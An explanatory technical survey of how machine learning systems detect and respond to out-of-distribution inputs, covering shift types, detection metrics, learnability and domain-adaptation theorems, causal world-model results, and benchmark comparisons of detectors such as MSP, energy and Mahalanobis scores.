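# How learned AI systems detect, respond to and learn from inputs unlike their training data

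## What it means for an input to be unlike the training data

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. If an engineer trains one on photographs of cats and dogs and then gives it a photograph of an airplane, it will label the airplane "cat" or "dog" because those are its only classes, and its confidence may be very high. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to explain why confidence is a poor guide to whether an input resembles the training data. The classifier learned features that separate cats from dogs, perhaps ear shape or muzzle length. If the airplane's nose happens to resemble a long muzzle, the classifier labels the picture a dog with high confidence, because training did not reward it for detecting that an airplane looks nothing like a dog overall.

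Statisticians describe the source of the engineer's photographs as a probability distribution, called the training distribution. An input from the same source is in-distribution, and one from a different source is out-of-distribution, or OOD. Training adjusts the numbers inside the program, called weights, until its answers on the examples are mostly right. Testing the program on new photographs from the same source gives a fair estimate of how often it will be right on that source, but not on other sources. Many settings of the weights produce the same answers about cats and dogs but different answers about airplanes, and the examples give no reason to prefer one of these settings to another.

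Most methods assume that the data a system meets in use will come from the same source as its training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a standard survey of the field, calls this the closed-world assumption. *At the Edge of Understanding* (Suresh, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) points out that the assumption underpins most machine learning theory and practice but rarely holds outside controlled research.

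### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between training and use in the probabilities of the pairs (X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the right answer. It matters a good deal which part of the distribution differs.

Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer for each input stays the same. A blurred photograph of a dog is still a photograph of a dog. Under label shift, the classes appear in new proportions. A classifier trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs might be used in a shelter where nine animals in ten are dogs. The animals look the same as before, but an ambiguous picture is now much more likely to show a dog. Under semantic shift, inputs come from a class that was not in the training data, like the airplane, so none of the classifier's labels is right. Yang and colleagues use "label shift" as another name for semantic shift, while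 *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) distinguishes the two, as this section does.

The right answer for an input can also change while the input stays the same, which is called concept drift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), another survey, gives the example of a negative word that people adopt as slang for something good. A system can't detect this change by examining the word alone.

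Researchers also grade semantic shift by how far the input is from the training data. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a wolf is a near OOD input and an airplane is a far one. Even far inputs are not always easy to detect, as the opening example shows.

Anomaly detection is a related task that identifies items differing markedly from a body of normal data, as when a factory camera picks out scratched parts on an assembly line. An anomaly can come from the same source as the normal data. A hairless cat, for example, may be a rare member of the population that supplied the training photographs, which makes it both anomalous and in-distribution. An anomaly detector also treats all normal data as a single class, whereas an OOD detector usually works alongside a classifier that must still tell cats from dogs.

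How different an input must be to count as out-of-distribution (OOD) depends partly on the application. Yang and colleagues define OOD inputs more broadly, as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize". A hospital may want its image classifier to refuse any scan that departs from the training conditions, even one that a doctor could read easily. The same policy would be a poor choice for a pet-photo app.

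### From raw scores to error rates

A neural network classifier works in stages. Its layers turn the pixels into a long list of numbers, the features, which represent the picture just before the final step. The last layer combines the features into one raw score for each class, called a logit. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. With logits z₁ to z_K for K classes, the probability of class k is

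p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

Suppose the model gives the airplane picture a logit of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". The exponentials are about 54.6 and 2.7, so the probabilities are 95% and 5%. These must add up to 100%, so the model cannot assign any probability to "neither". Only the gap between the logits matters, and logits of 14 and 11 would give the same 95%. The 95% therefore measures how strongly the model favors "dog" over "cat", not whether the picture shows an animal at all.

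An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores how unusual an input is, for example from the logits or features, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. The simplest common detector flags an input when the model's top probability is low. Researchers evaluate a detector on a mix of in-distribution and OOD inputs, knowing which are which.

AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen OOD input as more unusual than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Suppose four pictures of pets score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and two OOD pictures score 0.4 and 0.7. Of the eight possible pairs, the OOD picture has the higher score in seven, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a plot of correct acceptances against mistaken ones at every threshold.)

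FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. A "false positive" here is an OOD input accepted as in-distribution, which is the reverse of what most people would guess.

Neither measure depends on how common OOD inputs are, although their frequency can determine whether a detector is useful in practice. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 inputs are OOD and a detector catches all of them at the 95% threshold. Its FPR95 is zero, the best possible score, but it also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs. That produces 4,995 false alarms, so only about one flag in fifty is correct.

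### What a system can do with such an input

There are roughly five options, and they suit different shifts.

- Answer anyway. This is often right for a slightly blurred dog and always wrong for the airplane.
- Abstain, or defer to a person. A food classifier can reject a selfie instead of filing it under some dish, and a driving system can hand control to the driver.
- Fall back to a safe action, such as slowing down and stopping. This presupposes that a safe action exists, and a car can stop more easily than an aircraft in flight.
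- Adapt the weights during use, without correct answers to learn from. One common recipe for this test-time adaptation nudges the weights until the predictions on the new inputs become more confident. That may help with blur. Applied to the airplane, it would make the classifier surer of "dog".
- Update from the context: leave the weights alone and bring in new information, for example by retrieving a document or running a tool.

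In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish adaptation, which changes the model's state at least for a while, from extra computation, search and tool use, which typically leave no lasting change in it. They add that the boundary is not strict, because a system can learn from the results of a search.

### Flagging an input and generalising to it

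Two inputs can both be unlike the training data and yet call for opposite responses. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, use the example of a car's vision system to distinguish two goals, detection and generalisation. Detection applies when an object of no known kind lies in the road, and the designers want high uncertainty and an alarm. If it starts to snow, they want generalisation, meaning that the system goes on recognising ordinary objects with confidence.

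Training a classifier to detect new classes can make it less accurate on covariate-shifted images. Outlier exposure, a popular way to improve detection, adds unrelated images to the training set and teaches the classifier to spread its probability evenly over all classes when it receives one. When Li and colleagues did this with a small image network, detection of new classes improved on most of their benchmarks, but accuracy on covariate-shifted images fell by more than 10%. Zhang and colleagues compared a plain baseline with six existing methods that add detection training, and all six were less accurate than the baseline on corrupted images. Some lost about 15% of accuracy under slight noise.

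They also prove a bound for detectors that rely on softmax confidence:

error on covariate-shifted inputs ≥ C − √2 · (L − log K)^½ − 2d.

L is the detection loss, which measures how far the classifier's probabilities on new-class inputs are from an even spread over the K classes. Its minimum is log K, reached when the spread is perfectly even. As training pushes L towards log K, the middle term shrinks to zero and the lower bound on the error rises. C is a constant, and d measures how differently the available classifiers can behave on the two kinds of input. If d is large, the right-hand side may drop below zero, in which case the bound doesn't constrain the error. Zhang and colleagues argue that d is limited in practice, because inputs from new classes are so varied that some will resemble noisy versions of familiar things. This seems plausible for a wolf in fog but less so for an airplane.

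The usual methods do face this conflict, but it is not inevitable. The same paper proposes a training method that handles the two sorts of uncertainty separately, and reports top detection results on standard benchmarks with no loss of generalisation. The design of the networks creates a further difficulty. Engineers build them so that moving or altering a picture slightly leaves the prediction unchanged, and Li and colleagues observe that this makes the prediction poorly suited to detecting such changes.

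### Large language models

Everything so far assumes that someone knows what the training data were. For the cat-and-dog classifier, one can open the folder and look. But a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, learns to continue text from an enormous collection that its developer mostly does not disclose. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 transparency indicators and found an average of 41, 17 points lower than the year before, with training data among the persistently opaque areas. Publishing a model's weights does not ensure transparency, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both do so and scored 32 and 26.

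New laws have helped only a little. Since January 2026, California has required a "high-level summary" of the training data for generative systems. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), OpenAI's summary names publicly available internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data. These categories cover almost every possible source. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, so a researcher generally cannot look up whether a particular exam question was in the training text.

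Researchers work around this in two ways, neither of them fully satisfying. One is to infer from more open models. *OODBench* (2026), a test for models that take both images and text, estimates how far a set of unusual images overlaps with the training data of open models. It concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least nine open models in ten, and uses this as a premise in its argument about closed ones. But outsiders cannot check whether the developers of closed models collected similar data.

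The other way is to train a model on data one controls. Suresh and colleagues trained a small language model on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so that any typo would be new to it. They then gave commercial models MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with typos added to the questions. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small and now superseded OpenAI model, fell from 91.26% to 86.45%. Most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos, so detecting them did not ensure that it generalised to them. But the internet is full of typos, so a misspelt exam question is probably not outside that model's training distribution in the way it is outside the small model's.

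Language models also differ from the classifier in their outputs. They have no fixed list of classes for an input to fall outside, and they can abstain without extra machinery by writing "I don't know". The nearest counterpart to the airplane is perhaps a question about something that happened after the developer collected the training text. Unlike the classifier, a language model can be given the missing information in its prompt. If a user pastes in this morning's laboratory report, the model's answer about the patient can change without any change to its weights.

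### Tracking and fluency

Whether the answer depends on the report is a separate question, and philosophers call this kind of dependence "tracking". Robert Nozick proposed in 1981 that knowledge requires more than a true belief. *Knowledge and Scepticism* (Nozick, 1988), an abridged version of his argument, adds two conditions. The person would not believe the claim if it were false, and would believe it if it were true. A true belief that meets both conditions "tracks the truth".

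One of his examples, borrowed from Gilbert Harman, shows what the second condition is for. A dictator is killed and the newspapers report it, then all falsely deny it. One man misses the denials and still believes the dictator is dead. If he had read a later edition, he would have believed the dictator was alive, so he is right partly by luck.

The first condition is now usually called sensitivity and the second adherence, as Becker and Black explain in *The resilience of sensitivity*. Philosophers have heavily criticized the idea as a theory of knowledge, mainly because it seems to let a person know one thing without knowing something that obviously follows from it. These objections are much weaker against using sensitivity only to test whether an output depends on a fact. In this sense, a system tracks a fact if its output would have been different had the fact been different, whether or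 not the system has beliefs.

Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, supplies a good pair of cases. Two systems each report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, and both are right. The first is a calibrated laboratory assay. The second is a language model working from text alone, which produced the figure because figures like that are usual in such reports. Now suppose the sample had contained 5 mg. The assay would have given a different reading. The language model would have written 3.2 mg as before, in an equally assured sentence, since nothing about the sample ever reached it. (Reynolds himself uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick, for patterned support that makes a system's successes likely to hold up in neighbouring cases.)

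A reader can judge from the text whether a report is fluent, but not whether it tracks the facts, since the two reports about the lead are word for word the same. Testing for tracking requires changing the fact and seeing whether the output changes, or tracing how the fact could have reached the output. A model without access to current information can still be right about a great deal, because its training text came from people who measured things and corrected one another, but its answers cannot reflect changes that occur after training. Retrieval, sensors and tools can supply the new information. The output may still stay the same when the new fact is in the prompt, and that failure needs a different remedy from missing information.

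## What theorems prove about detection, adaptation and the need for a world model

Tests for tracking cover only the changes that testers think to make, while a theorem covers every case that meets its assumptions, including cases nobody has tried. But a real system may not meet those assumptions, and often nobody can check whether it does.

### Learning to detect what training never showed

An OOD detector usually learns from in-distribution examples alone. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines whether any algorithm can succeed this way. The algorithm chooses from a fixed collection of detectors and may face any of a range of situations, each pairing a source of in-distribution inputs with a source of OOD inputs. Detection is learnable if there is one algorithm whose error, in every situation, approaches the lowest the collection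 allows as it receives more in-distribution examples.

The error counts mistakes on both kinds of input. If a share α of the inputs in use are OOD, a detector h has the error

R_α(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h),

where R_in is its error rate on normal inputs and R_out its error rate on OOD inputs. Normal examples carry no information about α, so the algorithm needs a detector that does well whatever α turns out to be. The same detector must be close to the best available when OOD inputs are very rare and also when they are very common. Fang and colleagues turn this into a necessary condition. For every α,

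lowest R_α = (1 − α) · lowest R_in + α · lowest R_out.

The condition fails when normal and OOD inputs overlap. Suppose a detector should accept dogs and flag wolves, but a fifth of the dog photographs and half of the wolf photographs show only a grey shape in fog, with nothing to distinguish the species. A detector that accepts everything makes no mistakes on dogs, and one that flags everything makes none on wolves, so the right-hand side is zero. But a single detector must either accept or flag each foggy picture. If half of all inputs are wolves, accepting the foggy pictures misclassifies 25% of inputs and flagging them misclassifies 10%, so the lowest possible error is 10%, not zero. Flagging is the better policy only when wolves make up more than two-sevenths of the inputs, and a detector cannot learn that share from the dog photographs.

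If OOD inputs may come from anywhere, some possible situations will involve this kind of overlap. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is then not learnable unless the collection contains only one rule for what to flag, which leaves nothing to learn.

OOD detection can also fail when normal and OOD inputs never overlap. Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a collection of classifiers by its VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the collection can label in every possible way. In ordinary classification, a finite VC dimension normally means that enough examples will produce a good classifier. But Fang and colleagues prove that in OOD detection, a collection with finite VC dimension fails even without overlap, provided that for each input some detector would flag it and that there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. It fails because a collection of limited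 flexibility can't fit its boundary around every possible set of normal data. They prove similar results for AUROC, which doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so the need to choose one isn't the cause.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is learnable under certain restrictions. For detectors built from fully connected neural networks, when normal and OOD data don't overlap, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels can take about 10^7398 forms, so a guarantee that holds as examples accumulate has little practical value. Detection is also learnable when there are finitely many possible normal sources and, for each of them, one detector comes close to the lowest error on the normal data and on every OOD source that might accompany it. They conclude that nobody should expect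 one detector to work everywhere.

### Letting the amount of data depend on the case

These pessimistic results contrast with practice, where detectors do reasonably well on many benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that the pessimism comes partly from how learnability is defined. Fang and colleagues require a single number of examples to be enough in every situation, which Garov and Chaudhuri call uniform learnability. Garov and Chaudhuri also study non-uniform learnability, where the algorithm must eventually stop but may need more examples for some sources than for others.

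Suppose every OOD input lies more than a known distance τ from all normal inputs. A simple learner can then draw a ball of radius τ around each normal training example, accept whatever falls inside a ball and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input. Its only possible mistake is to flag normal inputs that no ball covers yet, and it can estimate how often this happens from fresh normal examples, without seeing any OOD inputs.

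How many examples this takes depends on how spread out the normal data are. If they lie evenly along a line of length 10 and τ is 0.5, each ball covers a length of 1, so covering 90% of the data takes at least nine examples. On a line of length 1,000 it takes at least 900. No single number of examples is enough for every length, so uniform learning is impossible, although the learner finishes on any given line. If the learner is also given a limit on how far the normal data extend, it can fix the number in advance, which makes uniform learning possible.

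Garov and Chaudhuri get the same pair of results for near OOD inputs without a clear gap, if the supports don't overlap and there is a known limit on how sharply one source's probability density can change between neighbouring points. If the OOD density is zero wherever normal data occur and can only rise gradually, it must be low just outside that region, so small balls around the training examples contain few OOD inputs.

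Detection also stays impossible in two or more dimensions if we assume only that the normal data fill a convex region, one without dents or holes. Convexity guarantees that everything between two normal examples is normal too. But if nearly all the normal data lie exactly on the edge of a disc, joining up any finite number of them gives a polygon that misses almost the whole edge. Detection becomes non-uniformly learnable if the normal data also have a density, which rules out concentrating them on the edge like this.

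Even non-uniform learning fails if the only assumption is that normal and OOD data have disjoint supports. If normal data is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after some number of examples the learner has to stop and accept nearly the whole interval. Another source could have a gap too narrow for that many examples to reveal, with all the OOD inputs inside it. The learner would again accept nearly everything, because the examples would look the same as before and nothing in them would indicate which tiny piece to leave out. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever the collection of detectors contains a perfect one. Garov and Chaudhuri disprove this with a collection of VC dimension 1, in which each detector accepts the interval from 0 to 1 except for a single point.

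The ball learner's assumptions are hard to satisfy in practice. It needs to know τ, and a developer who has no OOD inputs can't measure their distance from the normal ones. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a suitably trained network may separate the two kinds of input in its features. That is plausible for some benchmarks, but the cat-and-dog classifier's features can place an airplane among the dogs. Garov and Chaudhuri also leave open how their learner relates to the detectors people use.

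### How far accuracy can fall after a shift

Often a system has to answer whether or not it detects the shift. The best-known guarantee for this case comes from Shai Ben-David and colleagues, who proved it in 2010 in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns a classifier h that learns from labelled examples of a source distribution S and then meets a target distribution T:

error on T ≤ error on S + ½ · d(S, T) + λ.

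The divergence d compares S and T through the classifiers available to the learner. Any two of these classifiers disagree with each other on some fraction of source inputs and some fraction of target inputs, and d is twice the largest gap between these two fractions that any pair produces. Measuring disagreement doesn't require correct answers, so engineers can estimate d from unlabelled examples. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single available classifier achieves.

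Suppose the classifier h errs on 5% of source inputs, half the divergence is 15%, and λ is 2%. The bound on its target error is then 22%. To see why, suppose the best joint classifier, h*, errs on 1% of each distribution. On the source, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which is at most 6% of inputs. On the target, their disagreement can be at most 15 points higher, or 21%. Wherever h is wrong on the target, either it disagrees with h* or h* is also wrong, so h errs on at most 21% + 1% = 22% of target inputs. The true error could be much lower.

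Computing λ requires target labels, which are missing. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) points out that if λ is large, no available classifier does well on both distributions, and we cannot hope to find a good one for the target by training on the source.

This matters because a popular family of methods reduces only the divergence. These methods train a network until its features look alike for source and target, say for photographs and sketches of pets. The features could match perfectly but with sketched cats matched to photographed dogs, which would make the divergence zero and λ very large. A milder version of this does happen in practice. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites a finding that the best joint error was much higher on features from one such method, the Domain Adversarial Neural Network, than on features from an ordinary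 pre-trained image network.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also derives an impossibility result for targets that lie outside the region the source covers. For example, a classifier might learn from labelled adult X-rays and then be tested on children's X-rays, which look entirely different. Consider two possible worlds in which every child's X-ray has the opposite label, so a shadow that means disease in one world means health in the other. The labelled adult X-rays are identical in both worlds, so the classifier gives the same answers in both, and each answer about a child is right in only one of them. Its error rates on children in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, which means it is wrong at least half the time in at least one world. Unlabelled X-rays of children wouldn't help, because they would also be the same in both worlds.

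### How long recovery takes

The Ben-David bound describes one classifier and one shift. A model that adapts during use faces a stream of inputs whose source may change repeatedly, and its users care about how long it stays unreliable after each change. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the recovery complexity. For a tolerated excess error ε and a small failure probability, it is the number of steps after a shift until the chance of exceeding ε falls to that probability or below and stays there.

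Without labels, the model can't follow the true loss, which measures how wrong its answers are. It follows a substitute that needs only the inputs, such as the entropy of its predictions, which is low when they are confident. This helps only if changes to the weights that reduce the substitute also tend to reduce the true loss. Zhou and colleagues state the requirement through gradients, the directions in which each loss rises fastest:

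⟨∇substitute, ∇true⟩ ≥ a · ‖∇true‖² − z.

The left side is positive when the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. The number a measures how strongly they agree, and z allows for some mismatch.

When z is zero, the number of steps needed is at least proportional to

C / (B · a² · ε),

where B is the number of inputs per step. Halving the tolerated error doubles this minimum, and halving the agreement quadruples it. C is 1 for independent inputs and grows when successive inputs resemble each other, as video frames do. At C = 5, a batch of 100 frames is worth only 20 independent pictures. Zhou and colleagues also prove that plain gradient descent on the substitute comes within a logarithmic factor of the minimum, so a cleverer update rule could gain little without better feedback or further assumptions.

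Over a long run, the share of steps on which the model exceeds its target is at most the failure probability plus the share of steps spent recovering. With 10,000 steps, nine shifts, 100 steps per recovery and a failure probability of 5%, the bound is 5% + (10 × 100)/10,000 = 15%. With 99 shifts, the bound is 105%, which guarantees nothing. The operator could accept a larger ε to shorten each recovery, but that would loosen the target the model has to meet.

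Zhou and colleagues measure excess error against the nearby model that scores best on the substitute loss, not against the most accurate model. If the substitute loss is misleading, a model can recover completely by this standard and still be wrong much of the time. When the mismatch z is too large relative to ε, their guarantee no longer holds, and they argue that waiting longer cannot restore it.

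They also measured the agreement on three standard sets of corrupted images and found it was positive on all three. An entropy-based method called Tent improved accuracy on all 15 types of corruption in each set. When they fed the model strongly correlated inputs, the agreement turned negative and Tent's accuracy collapsed, which supports the idea that Tent's success depends on the agreement. But measuring the agreement requires the true loss, which requires labels, so someone running such a model in the field can't directly check whether the guarantee applies.

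### Why robust choices require a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) conclude in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that a system that copes with many shifts must have learned a causal model. A causal model describes which variables influence which others, and with what probabilities.

In this theorem, a shift is an intervention, meaning an outside change to some variable, such as forcing a sprinkler on. It can also be a mixture, in which chance decides which of several interventions takes place. An agent's regret is how far its expected payoff falls below that of the best possible choice. The theorem is that if an agent has low regret under every mixture of interventions from a broad class, its choices determine an approximate causal model of everything that influences the payoff. With zero regret the model is exact, and for small regret its errors grow in proportion to the regret.

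The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent's choice flips. Suppose an agent chooses between boots and shoes. It earns 1 for boots on wet ground or shoes on dry ground, and 0 otherwise. An investigator wants to infer, from the agent's choices alone, the probability p that the ground is wet when someone forces the sprinkler on.

1. Tell the agent that the sprinkler has been forced on. It chooses boots, so p is above one half.
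2. Tell it that someone has dried the ground. It chooses shoes.
3. Offer mixtures: with probability q someone forces the sprinkler on, and otherwise someone dries the ground. The ground is now wet with probability q × p, so the best choice flips from shoes to boots where q × p = ½.
4. Vary q until the choice flips. If that happens at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

The investigator then repeats the procedure with the sprinkler forced off. If the answer is 0.3, the sprinkler must influence the ground. A correlation alone would not have shown this, because a timer might control both the sprinkler and a hose, with only the hose wetting the ground. Forcing the sprinkler on or off would then have made no difference to the ground.

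The estimate is less precise when the agent is imperfect. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, its choice may flip anywhere between q = 0.594 and q = 0.656, so the investigator learns only that p lies between about 0.76 and 0.84. This imprecision can hide weak causal links. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 random simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, to see how the accuracy of the recovered model depends on the agent's regret.

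They also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can work out low-regret choices for these shifts. Together, the results limit what an agent can learn from data. Records of a disease and a symptom show how often they occur together, but in general not which causes which. Training on such records alone can't produce an agent that is robust to interventions on both, unless the data or the designer's assumptions establish the causal direction.

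### What the causal theorem assumes

The theorem requires competence across a very large set of shifts, including mixtures of interventions on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer shifts would reveal part of the causal model, but their theorem does not establish how much. They also assume that the best choice depends on the environment. If boots were always best, an agent could always wear them without knowing anything about sprinklers. The result holds for "almost all" environments; the exceptions are a few finely balanced ones in which a variable affects the payoff without ever changing its average.

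The theorem assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred. It still applies to an agent that copes without being told, because that agent would cope equally well if it were told and ignored the information. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment it is judged on. Labelling a picture usually meets this condition, but steering a robot does not.

The theorem shows that the agent has "learned" the causal model only in the sense that someone could reconstruct the model from the agent's choices. It does not show that the agent stores the model in any recognisable form or uses it to choose. A huge table listing the best choice for every mixture would also satisfy the theorem.

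### Many-step goals and unannounced shifts

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. The environment stays the same and the goals vary. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. The agent's behaviour then determines, for each action, the probability P that it leads from one given state to another, with an error of at most

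√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points at n = 101 and 0.75 points at n = 10,001. So even an agent that often fails must carry accurate information about its environment if it can pursue long enough goals. The proof again uses the point at which the agent switches its choice. The agent gets either-or goals, for example that an action should produce a certain outcome at most k times in n tries, or more than k times. The agent's choice indicates which option it is more likely to achieve, and the k at which it switches reveals the probability of the outcome.

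Agents that pursue only goals about the next step don't need a world model. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that behaves optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so its behaviour reveals nothing about them.

They also tested agents that break the theorem's assumptions, using a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the accuracy of the recovered world model. The model was still accurate on average, and it improved as the agents mastered longer goals. This is encouraging, though the environment was tiny and fully observable.

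An agent needs less knowledge to adapt to new goals than to new environments. For example, if it knows that pressing a button leaves the sprinkler on and the ground wet, it can plan without knowing whether one causes the other, but it does need to know this once someone interferes with the sprinkler.

Neither theorem explains how an agent works out which environment it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that are not told and must infer it from what happens to them. Suppose two environments require different actions at a place that looks the same in both. An agent that arrives there with the same memory in both will act the same way, and so choose the wrong action in at least one. A nearly optimal agent must therefore arrive with different memories. If it chooses the wrong action at most 10% of the time in each environment, someone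 who could read its memory at that place could tell the environments apart at least 90% of the time. Yamin, Deka and colleagues also note that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the causal theorem in 2025 to agents that affect their environment.

Yamin and colleagues built a small test called ForkWorld, in which an agent moves down a corridor to a fork and must reach either the upper or the lower end. The up and down controls work normally in one version of the world and are reversed in the other. An agent without memory succeeded 19% of the time, worse than the 50% it would get by guessing, because it often failed to commit to an arm before time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to predict the version from each agent's internal state. On the first visit to the fork, the classifier did no better than chance, because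 nothing in the corridor reveals the version. After the agents with memory had tried an arm and come back, it was right at least 97% of the time, but its accuracy for the agent without memory stayed at 50%.

Separate memories are much less than a world model. In ForkWorld, one bit of memory, recording "normal" or "reversed", would be enough to separate them. To show that memory also contains the local rules of the environment, Yamin and colleagues have to assume further that the memory is sufficient to predict how well the agent could do on a range of extra goals, each of which tests what an action leads to. They do not derive this assumption from good performance.

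### Fluent text does not meet the conditions

All the world-model theorems assume that a system is competent and conclude that it has a world model. A language model that writes a convincing page about sprinklers and wet ground has not shown that its choices would change correctly when someone dries the ground or disconnects the sprinkler. Similarly, if payoff depended on accuracy, the text-only system that reports 3.2 mg of lead whatever the sample contains would have high regret as soon as the sample changed, and the theorems would imply nothing about what it has learned.

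Poor performance would not imply that an agent lacks a world model. The agent might represent its environment well but plan badly, as Richens and colleagues point out, and its choices would then understate what it has learned. Its poor performance shows only that it falls short somewhere between having the information and acting on it.

No finite test can fully establish the competence that the theorems require, because there are infinitely many mixtures of interventions. A benchmark of unfamiliar environments such as ARC-AGI-3 samples a few of them. Good results on it are evidence that a system has a world model, and the evidence is stronger when the shifts are more varied. But the system might still have found a shortcut that works on the sample and fails elsewhere.

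## Benchmark tests of detectors built on classifiers

The learnability theorems rule out a detector that works for every OOD source, but an engineer may only need one that works for the sources likely to occur. Benchmarks test for this by running the detector on a mix of unseen images from the collection the classifier was trained on and images from a different collection. The tester computes AUROC and FPR95 from the detector's scores.

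In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) ran about 40 detection methods through a standard version of this test. In its CIFAR-10 benchmark, the classifier learns ten classes, such as airplanes, birds and trucks, from 50,000 tiny photographs. Another 9,000 photographs from the same collection are the normal inputs. The near OOD inputs are photographs of other objects, such as apples and bottles. The far OOD inputs are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Collections like these often overlap, so the team removed 1,203 images from one of the near sets and 1,305 from one of the far sets. In the larger ImageNet-1K benchmark, the classifier learns 1,000 classes from 1.2 million photographs.

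### How the detectors score an input

Most of these detectors leave the classifier as it is and apply a formula to its logits or features. The oldest and simplest, which flags an input when its top probability is low, is called the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

MSP(x) = max p_k.

The energy score uses the logits before softmax turns them into probabilities:

E(x) = −log[exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)].

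Suppose one picture gives the logits (4, 1, 0) and another gives (14, 11, 10). The gaps between the logits are the same, so both pictures have a top probability of 0.936, and MSP gives them the same score. Their energies are −4.07 and −14.07. Higher energy counts as more unusual, so an energy detector might flag the first picture and accept the second. This helps if familiar inputs tend to produce larger logits. They often do, but training doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar inputs will produce small ones.

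Two other scores use the features. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features f(x) are from the average features μ_c of the nearest class:

d(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within a class, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where ordinary examples vary a lot. If the standard deviation is 3 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a picture 3 units off in the first direction scores 1, while a picture 1.5 units off in the second scores 9.

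The nearest-neighbour score doesn't assume that each class forms a single cluster. It is the distance from the input's features to those of the k-th closest training example:

r_k(x) = ‖f(x) − f(x₍k₎)‖.

Outlier exposure, by contrast, changes the training. The engineer collects some unrelated images and minimises

loss = (average cross-entropy on normal images) + α · (average cross-entropy between the prediction and an even spread, on the unrelated images).

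Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for predicted probabilities that differ from the target, and α sets the weight of the second term. With two classes, a prediction of 95% dog and 5% cat on an unrelated image gives a cross-entropy of 1.52, while a 50–50 prediction gives the minimum, 0.69. After such training, a low top probability is a better sign that an input is unlike the training data.

### Results on near and far sets

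The table gives AUROC figures from Zhang and colleagues. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.901 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.619 | 0.747 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
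| Nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.816 | 0.932 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.848 | 0.890 | – | – |

No method is best on every benchmark, so someone choosing a detector for a new application can't rely on leaderboard rank alone. Nearest neighbours beats MSP on CIFAR-10 but loses to it on the near ImageNet sets, where the Mahalanobis distance is only a little better than guessing. ASH, a newer method that prunes and adjusts the features before scoring, reaches 0.957 on the far ImageNet-1K sets but only 0.753 on the near CIFAR-10 sets, well below plain MSP.

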